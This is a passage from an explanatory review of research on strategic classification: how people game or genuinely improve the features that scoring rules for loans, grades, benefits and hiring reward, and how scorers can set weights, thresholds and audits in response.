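The theorem applies to one user, or to many who all get the same return from each activity. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) report in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* that Tal Alon and colleagues extended the model to users with different returns and found that non-linear rules can then achieve more than linear ones.

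The classroom example shows how this can happen. Suppose one student gains 5 points an hour by cheating on the test and 3 by copying homework, while another gains 3 and 5. An hour of studying still adds 2 points to each mark. The first student studies only if the test's weight is between 33 and 40 percent, and the second only if it is between 60 and 67 percent, so no single weighting gets both to study. But if the teacher counts only the lower mark, both students study. Cheating and copying can raise the lower mark by at most 1.875 points an hour, with three eighths of the time spent on the easier trick and five eighths on the harder one, which is less than the 2 points from studying.

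Ahmadi and colleagues also describe work by Keegan Harris and colleagues, who repeated the original model over several rounds. As in the model by Huang and colleagues, only improvement lasts, so the scorer can induce a wider range of desirable behaviour. In the case where cheating adds 5 points, no weights get the student to study. But if an hour of studying also adds 1 point to each mark in the following term, it is worth 3 points over the two terms. With equal weights, cheating is worth only 2.5, so a student who cares about both terms equally will study.

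### Work that no feature measures

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published an influential model of a related problem, the *multitask* model, in 1991. In it, an employee divides attention between several tasks, and the employer can measure some much better than others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

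If all of a teacher's tasks draw on the same limited attention, a bonus for test scores makes an hour of test preparation more valuable to the teacher than an hour of anything else, and a larger bonus widens the gap. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary, provided that employees are willing to do some work without a bonus.

This advice can't come from Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, because its users care only about the score and always use all their effort, so multiplying or dividing every weight by ten doesn't change what they do. In the multitask model, the size of the reward matters because the reward competes with the employee's other motives and, since the measures are noisy, exposes the employee to luck. Holmström and Milgrom also arrive at linear rules, but as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, that result relies on a particular form of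 risk aversion, which the classroom model leaves out.

The choice between the two models depends on why people would do the desired thing. A weaker incentive may work well for a teacher who cares about pupils' curiosity, but it won't work for a student who would never study without a grade.

### Features that give the most score for the money

Ahmadi and colleagues use a simpler model in which the scorer accepts or rejects each user. A linear rule correctly separates qualified from unqualified users before anyone changes their features. Raising a feature costs the user a fixed amount per unit, and acceptance is worth 1. Raising an improvement feature makes the user better qualified, while raising a gaming feature does not.

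Users who want to raise their score put all their effort into the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If this is an improvement feature, the scorer can keep the original rule. Every user who can bear the cost of becoming qualified does so, and the scorer classifies everyone correctly. Problems arise when the feature with the highest ratio is a gaming feature.

Suppose a borrower is qualified if their scores for money-management skill and a pattern of card spending add up to at least 10. Gaining a point of skill costs 0.5. Gaining a point on the spending pattern costs 0.25 but changes nothing real. For a total cost of 1, a borrower can gain 2 points by improving or 4 by gaming. Under the original rule, everyone who starts with a total of 6 or more passes, and nobody improves.

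The scorer can raise the threshold to 14. Borrowers who started at 10 or more can reach it by gaming without spending more than the loan is worth, and nobody else can, so every decision is correct. But no unqualified borrower becomes qualified, and someone who started at exactly 10 spends the loan's full value on gaming.

The alternative is to halve the weight on the spending pattern. Both features now give 2 points for a cost of 1, and Ahmadi and colleagues assume that users choose improvement in a tie. But the new rule no longer matches the true qualification exactly, so the choice of threshold matters.

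| Borrower (skill, spending pattern) | True total at the start | Threshold of 8 | Threshold of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 9 | Improves to 10.5 and passes | Can't afford to pass |
| 6.5, 2 | 8.5 | Improves to 9 and passes while still unqualified | Improves to 10 and passes |
| 1, 9.5 | 10.5 | Fails although qualified | Fails although qualified |

Some borrowers stop improving too soon under the lower threshold, and some who could have become qualified give up under the higher one. The third borrower relied on the spending pattern, which now counts for less. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, with one improvement feature and one gaming feature, the best linear rule that encourages improvement can always have equal ratios like these. The scorer then compares this rule with the raised threshold and uses whichever has the higher number of correct acceptances minus wrong ones.

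With many features, a computer can quickly check whether any linear rule classifies everyone correctly and leads everyone who can become qualified to do so. If no such rule exists, finding the best rule of any shape that never accepts an unqualified user is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The problem is easier when the scorer chooses from a fixed list of criteria, such as the tracks a school could offer for a diploma. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026), a thesis that includes the joint work with Ahmadi, describes the procedure. The school starts with every track on the list, and each student picks the easiest one. If a student would graduate from a track without becoming qualified, the school removes the track. Students who had chosen it pick again, and the school repeats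 the check until every graduate is qualified. The remaining tracks produce as many qualified graduates as possible without any unqualified ones. But if the school will accept a few unqualified graduates to get more qualified ones, the problem becomes NP-hard again.

Naggita also ran simulations on three real datasets and one synthetic dataset, in which rejected users could change their features by a limited amount. Some scoring models were stricter because their training penalised wrong acceptances more heavily than wrong rejections. Stricter models generally made fewer errors, but when they were too strict, the features needed for acceptance were so hard to reach that fewer users tried to change, and the number of correct acceptances minus wrong ones fell. A scorer that makes no errors can therefore still do badly, because it correctly rejects people who might have become qualified.

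These simulations test the theory only loosely. Naggita sorted the features by hand into improvement and gaming, and the improvement features for the census data include a statistical sampling weight, which nobody can raise by effort.

### When changed features bring changed outcomes

All the results in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* depend on the assumption that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same after people respond to the scoring rule.

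Suppose half the borrowers with a feature value of 10 repay, and 60 percent of those with a value of 12 do. Borrowers will raise their value by up to 2 points to get the loan. A lender who ignores strategic responses sets the threshold at 10. A lender who thinks all responses are gaming sets it at 12, which only borrowers who started at 10 or more can reach.

The paper proves that the stricter rule never makes more errors than the naive one, even though the changes are real. Under the stricter rule, borrowers who start between 10 and 12 move up to 12 and repay more often than if they had stayed. Borrowers who start between 8 and 10 would move to 10 under the naive rule, where accepting them is no better than a coin toss. Under the stricter rule they don't move, and the lender rejects them, which is the right decision more often than not. The two rules give the same result for everyone else.

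The stricter rule makes fewer errors, but that doesn't make it better for borrowers. Those between 8 and 10 would have improved a little and received a loan under the naive rule, but under the stricter rule they neither improve nor receive a loan.

For a single feature, the paper places the threshold with the fewest errors between 10 and 12. The upper limit seems to need a further condition, because if all the borrowers above 10 started at 11.5, they could also reach a threshold of 13, and they would repay more often there than at 12.

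In experiments with American census data on income, a rule that ignored people's responses had an error rate of 41 percent, compared with 20 percent for a rule that accounted only for gaming and 6 percent for one that allowed for improvement. On law school data, however, the rule that accounted only for gaming had an error rate of 30 percent, compared with 5 percent for the rule that ignored responses. The proof compares the best possible rules of each kind, and a rule trained on real data may perform much worse than the best possible one. The researchers also used the relation they had assumed to generate the outcomes after people responded, so the experiments can't show whether that assumption is true.

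### Why a scorer who expects gaming becomes stricter

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also find that a scorer who anticipates responses usually sets a higher threshold, but for a different reason. In the earlier example of their model, users less than 3 points short of the threshold gamed the score, those between 3 and 15 points short improved, and those further away did nothing. These ranges move with the threshold.

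| Starting score | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | Improve | Do nothing |
| 58 | Game | Improve |
| 61 | Pass without acting | Improve |
| 63 | Pass without acting | Game |

The user at 58 is probably unqualified. With a threshold of 60, gaming gives this user an 80 percent chance of acceptance. With a threshold of 65, gaming is too unlikely to work, so the user improves instead. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that improvement always makes a user qualified, so the scorer gains a good borrower in place of a bad one. The users who now game start between 62 and 65. More of them were already qualified, and the scorer profits from accepting them.

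The scorer raises the threshold only to increase its own profit, so this works even if it doesn't care about improvement. The higher threshold leaves some users worse off. The user at 63, who used to pass without doing anything, now has to game to pass, and the user at 47 gives up on improving.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under several conditions, the stricter threshold increases improvement overall. One condition is that the scores of unqualified users span a narrower range than the band in which users improve, which limits how many of them the stricter threshold can push out of reach. Another is that improvement doesn't cost so much that users only game. If it does, a higher threshold reduces gaming by unqualified users but doesn't lead anyone to improve.

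The result can also reverse. In simulations based on American credit scores, the scorer that anticipated responses set a lower threshold than the naive scorer when only a small share of applicants was qualified at the start. The naive scorer is very strict with such a group because it expects most applicants to default. The other scorer can presumably be more lenient because it expects many to improve.

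Fairness requirements can weaken the incentive to improve. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh consider equal acceptance rates for different groups, and equal acceptance rates for the qualified members of each group. To meet either requirement, a scorer typically lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raises it for the advantaged group. Lowering the threshold moves the bands down. If it falls from 60 to 55, a user at 54 who would have improved is now close enough to game the score instead, and a user at 56 passes without doing anything.

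In the simulations, 34 percent of Black borrowers and 76 percent of white borrowers were qualified at the start. When the scorer ignored strategic responses, both fairness requirements reduced improvement among Black borrowers. They also failed to produce the intended equality, because the scorer had calculated the acceptance rates before borrowers responded. A scorer who anticipated responses could equalise acceptance rates with only a modest cut in the threshold, because borrowers' improvement closed part of the gap.

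Less improvement doesn't necessarily leave the disadvantaged group worse off, because people who pass at a lower threshold get the loan without having to improve. The simulated scorer also sets a separate threshold for each racial group, which American law forbids lenders to do.

### Audits and penalties

A scorer can leave the rule as it is and make misreporting more expensive. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study how to do this when audits cost money. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can't check every claim, so it must decide which to audit and how often.

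In their model, each user belongs to a category that determines an honest payment, but can claim to belong to another. An audit always reveals a false claim. Suppose the lower category pays 1, the higher one pays 2, and the penalty for a false higher claim is 4. If the agency audits a share *p* of the higher claims, a false claim is worth 2 − 4*p* on average, and an honest lower claim is worth 1. Lying therefore pays if *p* is below 25 percent. In general, the agency has to audit more than

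(payment for the false claim − honest payment) ÷ penalty

of the claims. At 24 percent every user in the lower category lies, and at 26 percent none does.

With more than two categories, only the people who would be paid least for telling the truth lie, and they all make whichever false claim is worth most. They can claim a category far from their own because the penalty doesn't grow with the size of the lie. This differs from models in which each additional point of gaming costs more.

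A higher penalty lets the agency audit less. If the penalty doubles to 8, the agency needs to audit only 12.5 percent of the higher claims. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never leaves the scorer worse off, because the scorer can reduce audits in proportion and keep everyone's incentives the same. They mention that Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid amount plus a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, catching about 5 percent of evaders would be enough to make evasion unprofitable on average.

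A limited budget creates a further problem, because each false claim makes the others less likely to be audited. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 500 in each category, and the agency can afford 200 audits. If everyone is honest, it can audit 40 percent of the higher claims, which is enough to make lying unprofitable. If everyone claims the higher payment, it can audit only 20 percent, and lying pays. Both outcomes are stable. Das and colleagues plan for the worse one, and show that the agency needs more than 250 audits to rule it out.

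Tolerating the lies is sometimes cheaper than stopping them. If 950 of the 1,000 applicants are entitled to the higher payment, stopping the other 50 from lying takes about 240 audits. At a cost of 1 per audit, the agency would spend 240 to save 50. In simulations with three categories, Das and colleagues also find that the best policy is to let everyone claim the top category when most people belong to it.

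Audits can also make an otherwise ineffective scoring rule work. In the classroom where cheating adds 5 points an hour, suppose the teacher catches 20 percent of cheating and takes away the points it earned. Cheating then adds 4 points an hour on average, and only equal weights make studying as good as cheating. If the teacher catches 40 percent, the average falls to 3, and the rule works as long as neither weight exceeds two thirds.

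Users in Das and colleagues' model can only lie or tell the truth, so it can't show whether those who stop lying will improve. They may instead game the score without making false statements, as with the raised credit limit. The model also assumes that audits never mistake an honest claim for a false one. When such mistakes happen, raising the penalty also harms the honest people who are wrongly penalized.

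### What the scorer has to know

All of these models give the scorer a good deal of information about the people it scores.

| Model | What the scorer knows |
|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Raghavan | How much each activity adds to each feature |
| Holmström and Milgrom | The employee's cost of effort and attitude to risk, and how noisy each measure is |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | The true qualification rule, the cost of raising each feature, and which features are gaming features |
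| *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* | The cost of raising each feature, and how features relate to outcomes (known or estimated) |
| Alhanouti and Naghizadeh | The costs and effects of gaming and improving, and the scores of qualified and unqualified users in each group |
| Das and colleagues | The payments, penalties and audit costs, and how many users belong to each category |

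Some of this information is easier to get than the rest. An agency sets its own payments and often knows the penalties. If it doesn't know how many people belong to each category, it can use a method from Das and colleagues to learn a good audit policy over many rounds. But a teacher can't look up how many points an hour of cheating adds.

Small mistakes can matter a lot, because users in these models switch completely once another action becomes slightly better. Suppose the teacher believes that an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark and gives the test a weight of 60 percent. If it really adds 4, an hour of cheating raises the grade by 2.4 points, and every student cheats. With equal weights, students would still have no reason to prefer cheating. When studying raises both marks equally and the teacher isn't sure which one is easier to game, equal weights leave the most room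 for error.

It is harder still to know which features are gaming features, since past records show only which ones predict the quality.

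## Models of what a scorer can learn from people who respond

To distinguish gaming features from other features, a scorer has to know how changing a feature affects the underlying quality. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) define gaming and improvement by this same effect in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*.

### Gaming and improvement as cause and effect

A causal graph describes each user, with an arrow from A to B meaning that changing A can change B. A user responds to a scoring rule by changing some features, and the effects spread only in the direction of the arrows. The response is improvement if these effects raise the underlying quality, and gaming if they change the score but not the quality.

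A software company might filter job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributors may be better engineers because contributing builds skill, or because skilled engineers like to contribute. Past applications could look the same in both cases. If the company rewards contributions, applicants will contribute more either way, but they will become better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

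An employer who rewards punctuality faces the same problem. Productive workers may well arrive on time, but Miller and colleagues cite a study by Timothy Gubler and colleagues as evidence that getting people to arrive on time doesn't make them more productive.

For a whole population, the improvement due to a rule is

average quality after people respond − average quality before.

If the average improvement is above zero, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. A rule can count as encouraging improvement even when most people game it. For example, if 30 out of 100 employees raise their output by 2 units and the other 70 only learn to clock in early, the average improvement is 0.6 units. Miller and colleagues therefore also define improvement separately for each group of people with the same starting features.

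Whether a scoring rule leads to gaming depends on the costs as well as on the causal graph. An exam mark doesn't cause ability, but students still learn when learning is the least costly way to raise the mark. A scorer who tries to prevent gaming by dropping every feature that doesn't cause the quality may therefore drop some that encourage improvement. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which practice raises ability, ability raises the mark, and the rule rewards only the mark. With one set of costs that fits their conditions, the student raises the mark by 1.25 and practice by 0.75, so ability also rises by 0.75. This response costs about 0.63, while raising the mark by the same amount without any practice would cost 0.98.

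The causal definition of "gaming" depends only on what happened to the quality the scorer cares about, although people often use the word as a reproach. Miller and colleagues mention an argument by Jenna Burrell and colleagues that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them, whether or not their response counts as gaming.

### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

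Suppose a program for designing incentives takes records of past users and the cost of changing each feature, then either returns a scoring rule that raises the underlying quality or reports that no such rule exists. Miller and colleagues prove that such a program could also be used to discover causes.

1. The owner picks two linked quantities, such as punctuality and productivity. The records show the link but not which one affects the other.
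2. The owner enters productivity as the quality to raise. For the costs, the owner enters that people can change their punctuality for free, and that changing anything else costs more than any score is worth.
3. If punctuality affects productivity, some change in punctuality raises average productivity. A suitable rule exists, and the software has to return one.
4. If productivity affects punctuality, no change in punctuality can raise productivity, so the software has to report failure.

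The answer gives the direction of the arrow, and asking once for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph. Records alone are generally not enough to determine these directions, so a method that reliably finds good incentives must get causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment or an assumption.

The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. This assumption can fail if every change helps some people exactly as much as it harms others. Miller and colleagues stress that they haven't shown the problem to be unsolvable, since a scorer can often run an experiment.

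The models in which scorers choose weights to induce effort all assume causal knowledge of this kind. Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher, for example, knows how many points an hour of studying adds. Other models build the knowledge into the costs by assuming that an action costs something only if it raises the user's quality, and that larger improvements cost more. Miller and colleagues point out that anyone who could write down such costs could work out the causes from them, since a feature that costs nothing to raise or to lower isn't a cause.

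### Responses as experiments

A scorer may be able to get the missing knowledge from the users. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university whose records show that an applicant's school grades and the make of car the parents drive to the visit day both predict success. If the university gives weight to the car, families will rent expensive ones. Renting a car doesn't improve how a student does at university, so the link between cars and success weakens, and the university's next estimate gives the car less weight. Giving weight to grades leads applicants to study harder and then do better at university, so the link between grades and success holds.

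In one model, the scorer announces a weight for each feature, and each user spends a budget on whichever feature has the highest ratio of weight to cost. The scorer then observes the outcomes, re-estimates the weights from all the data so far, and announces the new weights.

Suppose two features are always equal in the old records, and the outcome depends only on the first. Someone with values of 3 and 3 has an outcome of 3. A rule that gives each feature a weight of one half predicts perfectly, as does any other pair of weights that adds up to 1. Now suppose the second feature is easy to change, and people raise it by 4. The half-and-half rule predicts 5 for someone with values of 3 and 7, but the outcome is still 3. Only weights of 1 and 0 fit both the old records and the new ones, so the scorer can learn from the gaming that only the first feature matters, which it could not learn from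 the old records alone.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that this works in general for features that enough people change. The scorer learns nothing about a feature that nobody changes, so it can keep giving that feature the wrong weight. Suppose a unit of feature A adds 1 to the outcome, a unit of feature B adds 2, and both are equally hard to change. If the starting rule gives A more weight, everyone changes A. The scorer correctly estimates A's weight as 1 but has no evidence about B, and a common default is to set B's weight to zero. Nobody then has a reason to change B, so its weight stays at zero although B matters twice as much as A.

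The scorer can fix this by giving a large weight to an untested feature whenever the data don't determine that feature's weight. People respond by changing the feature, and after about as many rounds as there are features, the scorer has tested them all. In the meantime, the scorer judges people by features that may be irrelevant, and some people spend money to improve them. For loans, each round would also take a year or two.

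The method also requires people to really change their features. Applicants who invent an income of $45,000 repay no more often than before, so a lender that re-estimates its rule from their records will conclude that income matters less than it does. Raising a credit limit, as in the lending example, is more informative because it really lowers utilisation. If borrowers with raised limits keep defaulting at the old rate, the lender learns that lower utilisation doesn't cause repayment.

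Bechavod and colleagues assume that changing one feature doesn't change the others. If people always changed two features together, the scorer couldn't tell which of them had affected the outcome.

### Accuracy when outcomes can change

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) show in *Causal Strategic Classification* that a scorer that wants only accurate predictions also needs to know which features are causes. They distinguish causal features, which affect the outcome, from correlative ones, which only reflect causes the scorer can't see. For example, income may affect whether a borrower repays, while education may only reflect the borrower's social background.

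Suppose 40 percent of people with a feature value of 8 repay their loans, and 60 percent of those with a value of 10 do. The two groups are the same size, and everyone at 8 moves up to 10 to get a loan. If the feature is correlative, those who moved still repay 40 percent of the time, so the repayment rate at 10 drops to 50 percent. A lender who knows how people respond can calculate this in advance from the old records.

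If the feature is causal and unrelated to the hidden causes, the old relation between the feature and repayment still holds, as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes. Those who moved now repay 60 percent of the time, and only the number of people at each value changes. This case is easier to handle in principle, but people may end up at values for which the lender has few past cases.

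Horowitz and Rosenfeld designed a learning method that accounts for both effects. In its early rounds, it steers people towards values with few records to learn what happens there. On card fraud data, it was 88 percent accurate, compared with 78 percent for a method that treated every response as gaming and 67 percent for one that ignored responses.

They also altered a spam dataset so that raising one feature helped up to a point and then did harm. The method that treated every response as gaming encouraged people to go past that point, and 7 percent of them went from a good outcome to a bad one.

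Since the researchers simulated the responses and used their own model to generate the outcomes, these results show mainly that the method works when its assumptions hold. The method also needs someone to label each feature as causal or correlative beforehand. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some features, accuracy fell gradually. Even with every label wrong, the method was at least about as accurate as the one that treated every response as gaming.

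A rule that uses only causal features can sometimes avoid all errors, according to *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026). Suppose everyone who earns over $40,000 repays a loan, nobody who earns under $30,000 does, and repayment in between depends on something the lender can't see. The lender sets the threshold for a loan at $40,000. If everyone in the middle band can and will raise their income to $40,000, they all repay. People who start below $30,000 either reach $40,000 and repay too, or stay below it and would have defaulted.

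This fails if raising one's income costs more than the loan is worth, which seems likely when the gap is $10,000. The lender then rejects borrowers in the middle band who would have repaid.

### Users who don't know what affects what

The users in these models know the rule and what happens when they change a feature. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, study users who are unsure of the rule's weights or of how strongly one feature affects another. The scorer in their model can also prefer some kinds of improvement to others. For example, a doctor may want patients to lower their cholesterol through diet rather than medication, although both reduce the risk of heart disease.

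A user wants to pass the threshold with a certain probability, say 90 percent, at the lowest cost. If the user's uncertainties about different features are unrelated and the cost has a common quadratic form, the effort that goes into each feature is proportional to

expected contribution to the score ÷ (*k*₁ + *k*₂ × variance of that contribution),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are positive numbers that are the same for every feature. Users put more effort into features that they expect to matter and less into those they are unsure about. Uncertainty can also lead them to spread their effort. When each unit of change in a feature costs the same, a fully informed user changes only the feature with the best return, but an unsure one may change several as a hedge.

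In a simulation of heart disease risk, the scoring rule used only conditions that a doctor can measure, such as high blood pressure and obesity, and gave no weight to diet, exercise, smoking or alcohol. Simulated patients still put much of their effort into changing these habits, because each change improves several of the measured conditions.

As patients became less sure of the rule, they shifted their effort towards treating the conditions directly. A change of diet affects several conditions, so its effect on the score depends on several unknown weights and is less certain than the effect of a pill for one condition. A scorer that keeps its rule secret to prevent gaming may therefore also discourage the changes it most wants.

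The size of these effects is doubtful. The researchers took the strength of each link from a survey in which experts rated how likely the link was to be causal. An expert can be certain that a causal link exists and still think it is weak.

### When differences in gaming ability hide the quality

A scorer can know exactly which features people game and still be unable to tell good users from bad ones. The example of the borrower with the helpful accountant showed that unequal gaming ability can separate two equally good users. It can also put a worse user ahead of a better one. Suppose two users have qualities of 50 and 60. If each can add 15 points by gaming, their scores are 65 and 75, and the order is right. If only the user at 50 can add 15 points, the scores are 65 and 60, and the worse user comes out ahead. The second case has less gaming, so the harm comes from the difference in gaming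 ability, not the amount of gaming.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Muddled Information* that this gets worse as more depends on the score. People's features then reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would have done without an incentive. Showing the features to more observers can have the same effect. For instance, if landlords and employers start checking credit scores, borrowers have more reason to game them, and the scores may become less useful to lenders.

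In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik work out how a scorer should respond. Let *q* be a user's quality and *g* their gaming ability, each measured as a difference from the average. When the scorer gives the feature a weight of *b*, the user raises it by *b* × *g*, so the scorer sees *q* + *bg*. The score is *b* times this, and its error is

*b*(*q* + *bg*) − *q* = *b*²*g* − (1 − *b*)*q*.

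A low weight makes the scores too similar, and a high weight makes them depend too much on gaming. If *q* and *g* are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error is (1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴.

| Weight | Error from scores that are too similar | Error from gaming | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

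A scorer who estimated the rule before anyone gamed it would choose a weight of 1. Once people respond, that weight is no better than giving everyone the same score. If the scorer then re-estimates, the weight falls to 0.5. People game less at this weight, so the next estimate rises to 0.8. The one after falls to 0.61, and the weight settles at about 0.68, where re-estimating gives the same weight again.

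A weight of 0.68 fits the existing data best. Lowering it slightly does almost no harm to that fit and noticeably reduces gaming, so the total error is lowest at a smaller weight, about 0.59. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below the one at which re-estimation settles. When quality and gaming ability are unrelated, it is at most about 21 percent lower. Both weights fall towards zero as gaming ability varies more.

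The lower weight is hard to maintain. When the scorer uses 0.59, the weight that best fits the new data is 0.74, so an analyst who looks only at the data will recommend raising the weight. A government agency or a dominant search engine may be able to keep it low anyway. Competing banks probably can't, because a bank that underuses credit data will make worse loans than its rivals while borrowers go on gaming for the other banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore see a possible role for government intervention in such markets.

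This advice depends on what the feature measures and what the scorer wants. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in a presentation of the same paper, note that the best weight is higher if the effort people put into the feature is productive. A scorer that wants to find people with high gaming ability, such as a firm hiring a specialist in search rankings, should set the weight above the level where re-estimation settles, at least when gaming ability doesn't tend to go with low quality. Gamba and Hennessy's case for extra weight also differed, because their borrowers could inflate the feature only by one fixed amount, and a high weight led all of them to do it.

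### When costly signals are informative

The economist Michael Spence described the opposite situation in a 1973 model of education. Suppose employers pay an extra 100 to workers with a certain degree, and the degree costs an able worker 60 in effort and a less able worker 120. Only able workers will earn the degree, so employers can identify them even if it teaches nothing.

Taking this degree is gaming by the causal definition, because it changes the feature but not the quality. It is still informative, because better workers find it easier to get. In the earlier example, if the user at 60 is the one who can add 15 points, the scores are 50 and 75, which is the right order. Frankel and Kartik note that when better users always find each further step easier, a scorer can match every decision to the user's quality and gains nothing by lowering the weight.

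The gap in costs has to be large enough for the stakes. If the extra pay rises to 150, less able workers take the degree too. Employers could tell the two groups apart again by requiring a course twice as long, which would cost able workers 120 and the others 240. But able workers would then spend twice as much to prove the same thing.

Differences in gaming costs can therefore reveal quality or hide it, depending on whose costs are low. An exam is close to Spence's case if able students find it easy to prepare for, and closer to Frankel and Kartik's if preparation depends on family money.

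### Who pays for a stricter rule

A stricter threshold can prevent errors but still leave qualified people worse off. According to Bechavod and colleagues, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that rules that resist gaming have a social cost, because even qualified people must spend effort on their features to pass.

Suppose users are qualified if they have 50 points or more, acceptance is worth 1 and each extra point costs 0.1, so users will add up to 10 points. The scorer can avoid every error by raising the threshold to 60, just as it could in the earlier example of money-management skill and card spending. But a qualified user who starts at 55 then has to add 5 points, at a cost of 0.5, to get the acceptance they already deserved.

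The burden is heavier for people with higher costs. If each point costs members of a second group 0.2, perhaps because they can't afford a tutor, they will add at most 5 points. Those who started between 50 and 54 are qualified but can't reach 60, and those who started at 55 have to spend 1 instead of 0.5. If the scorer lowers the threshold to 55 for everyone, it judges the second group correctly, but unqualified members of the first group who started between 45 and 49 now pass too. Lily Hu and colleagues, whose work Bechavod and colleagues also summarise, found that unequal ability to game inevitably leads to unfair outcomes.

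Users can be worse off on average even when more of them improve. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's experiment on card fraud, outcomes improved for about 12 percent of users under the most accurate rule, compared with 0.3 percent under the rule that ignored responses. But users' average benefit minus their costs, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.65 under the most accurate rule and 0.25 under the other.

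Góis and colleagues reply that Milli's result applies when the features don't affect the outcome. They argue that a scorer who anticipates responses and uses causal features may leave people better off in the long run, because gaming can harm people in ways they overlook at the time. For example, a borrower who games their way to a loan they can't repay will eventually default. A rule that gets them to raise their income first could prevent that. This argument is less reassuring for people who don't have the means to improve.

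### Hiring when applicants use AI

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) combines the problems of hidden quality and wasted effort in a model of hiring. AI tools make it easier to produce a polished application, and some applicants are much better at using them than others. Qian and Yu cite studies suggesting that employers already get less information from tailored applications.

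In the model, an employer has a fixed number of jobs and sees each applicant's credentials and work history, which nobody can fake. The employer also cares about a hidden quality, such as judgement or diligence, and can ask for a report about it, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Submitting a report that matches the applicant's true quality takes no effort, but inflating it does. Applicants with higher gaming ability can inflate it more for the same effort. Qian and Yu judge a hiring rule by the value of the people it selects minus the applicants' effort.

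These models assume that among applicants with the same credentials, gaming ability is unrelated to hidden quality. For example, a surgeon's skill at polishing a CV with AI probably has little to do with their skill at surgery. This assumption rules out Spence's case. It also doesn't account for evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most. That pattern would probably make a good report an even poorer sign of quality.

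A simple version of the model shows what happens as gaming ability varies more among applicants. Hidden quality runs from 0 to 1, and a job is worth 1. Inflating a report by some amount costs (amount ÷ gaming ability)², so applicants will inflate it by at most their gaming ability. Every value of gaming ability in the given range is equally likely.

| Range of gaming ability | Report required | Chance of passing with hidden quality 0 | Chance of passing with hidden quality 1 |
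|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 101 to 102 | 102.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 to 101 | 51.5 | 49.5% | 50.5% |

If everyone gets better at gaming by the same amount, the employer can raise the requirement and learn as much as before, but successful applicants then spend almost the full value of the job on inflating their reports. If only some applicants get much better, passing depends almost entirely on gaming ability.

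Qian and Yu prove that as applicants' gaming ability varies more widely, the benefit of using reports disappears and the best policy approaches hiring by credentials and work history alone. They call this "strategic feature collapse". Frankel and Kartik's work implied the same for rules that give the report a fixed weight, but Qian and Yu's proof covers every possible rule, including those that hire some applicants by lottery.

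Hiring by credentials overlooks good applicants whose credentials are weak. Qian and Yu propose a rule with two tracks. The employer hires applicants with strong credentials without asking for a report. Some applicants whose credentials fall short can still be hired if they submit a report that meets a very demanding standard. The employer makes room for them by slightly raising the credentials required to be hired without a report.

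The standard has to be so high that gaming ability alone can't meet it. If gaming ability runs from 1 to 101 and the required report is 101.5, only applicants with a hidden quality above 0.5 can pass. Very few do, since even an applicant with a hidden quality of 1 has a 0.5 percent chance. But everyone who passes has above-average hidden quality, and they can be better hires than the people they replace, who only just qualified on their credentials. Since passing costs them nearly the full value of the job, the track is worthwhile only if the improvement in hires exceeds that cost.

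Qian and Yu prove that when the spread in gaming ability is large, this rule captures nearly all of the benefit that any rule could get from reports, but that benefit is small. In one of their examples, hiring by credentials alone has a value of 1.375 per applicant, and the best possible use of reports adds only about 0.01 divided by the spread. If gaming ability has no upper limit, the benefit shrinks even faster as the spread grows.

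The employer also has to know the upper limit fairly precisely. If the best gamers can reach 103 instead of 101, a required report of 101.5 lets through 1.5 percent of applicants with a hidden quality of 0 and 2.5 percent of those with a hidden quality of 1. The standard then no longer separates good applicants sharply from bad ones, and an employer could easily misjudge the limit while AI tools keep changing. The second track also doesn't help a good applicant who has weak credentials and is bad at using AI, because passing requires both high hidden quality and nearly the highest gaming ability.

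An employer that cares only about whom it hires has little reason to spare applicants effort. Qian and Yu construct a case in which a report requirement doesn't change who gets the jobs, but the successful applicants spend almost the full value of their jobs to meet it. Dropping the requirement would save applicants nearly everything they spend, but the employer would gain nothing.

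## A field experiment in Kenya that measured what gaming costs

Most of these models assume that the scorer knows what gaming costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured those costs in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They paid people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones, and inferred from the responses how hard each behaviour was to change. They then used the costs to design scoring rules, which they tested on people who had an incentive to game them.

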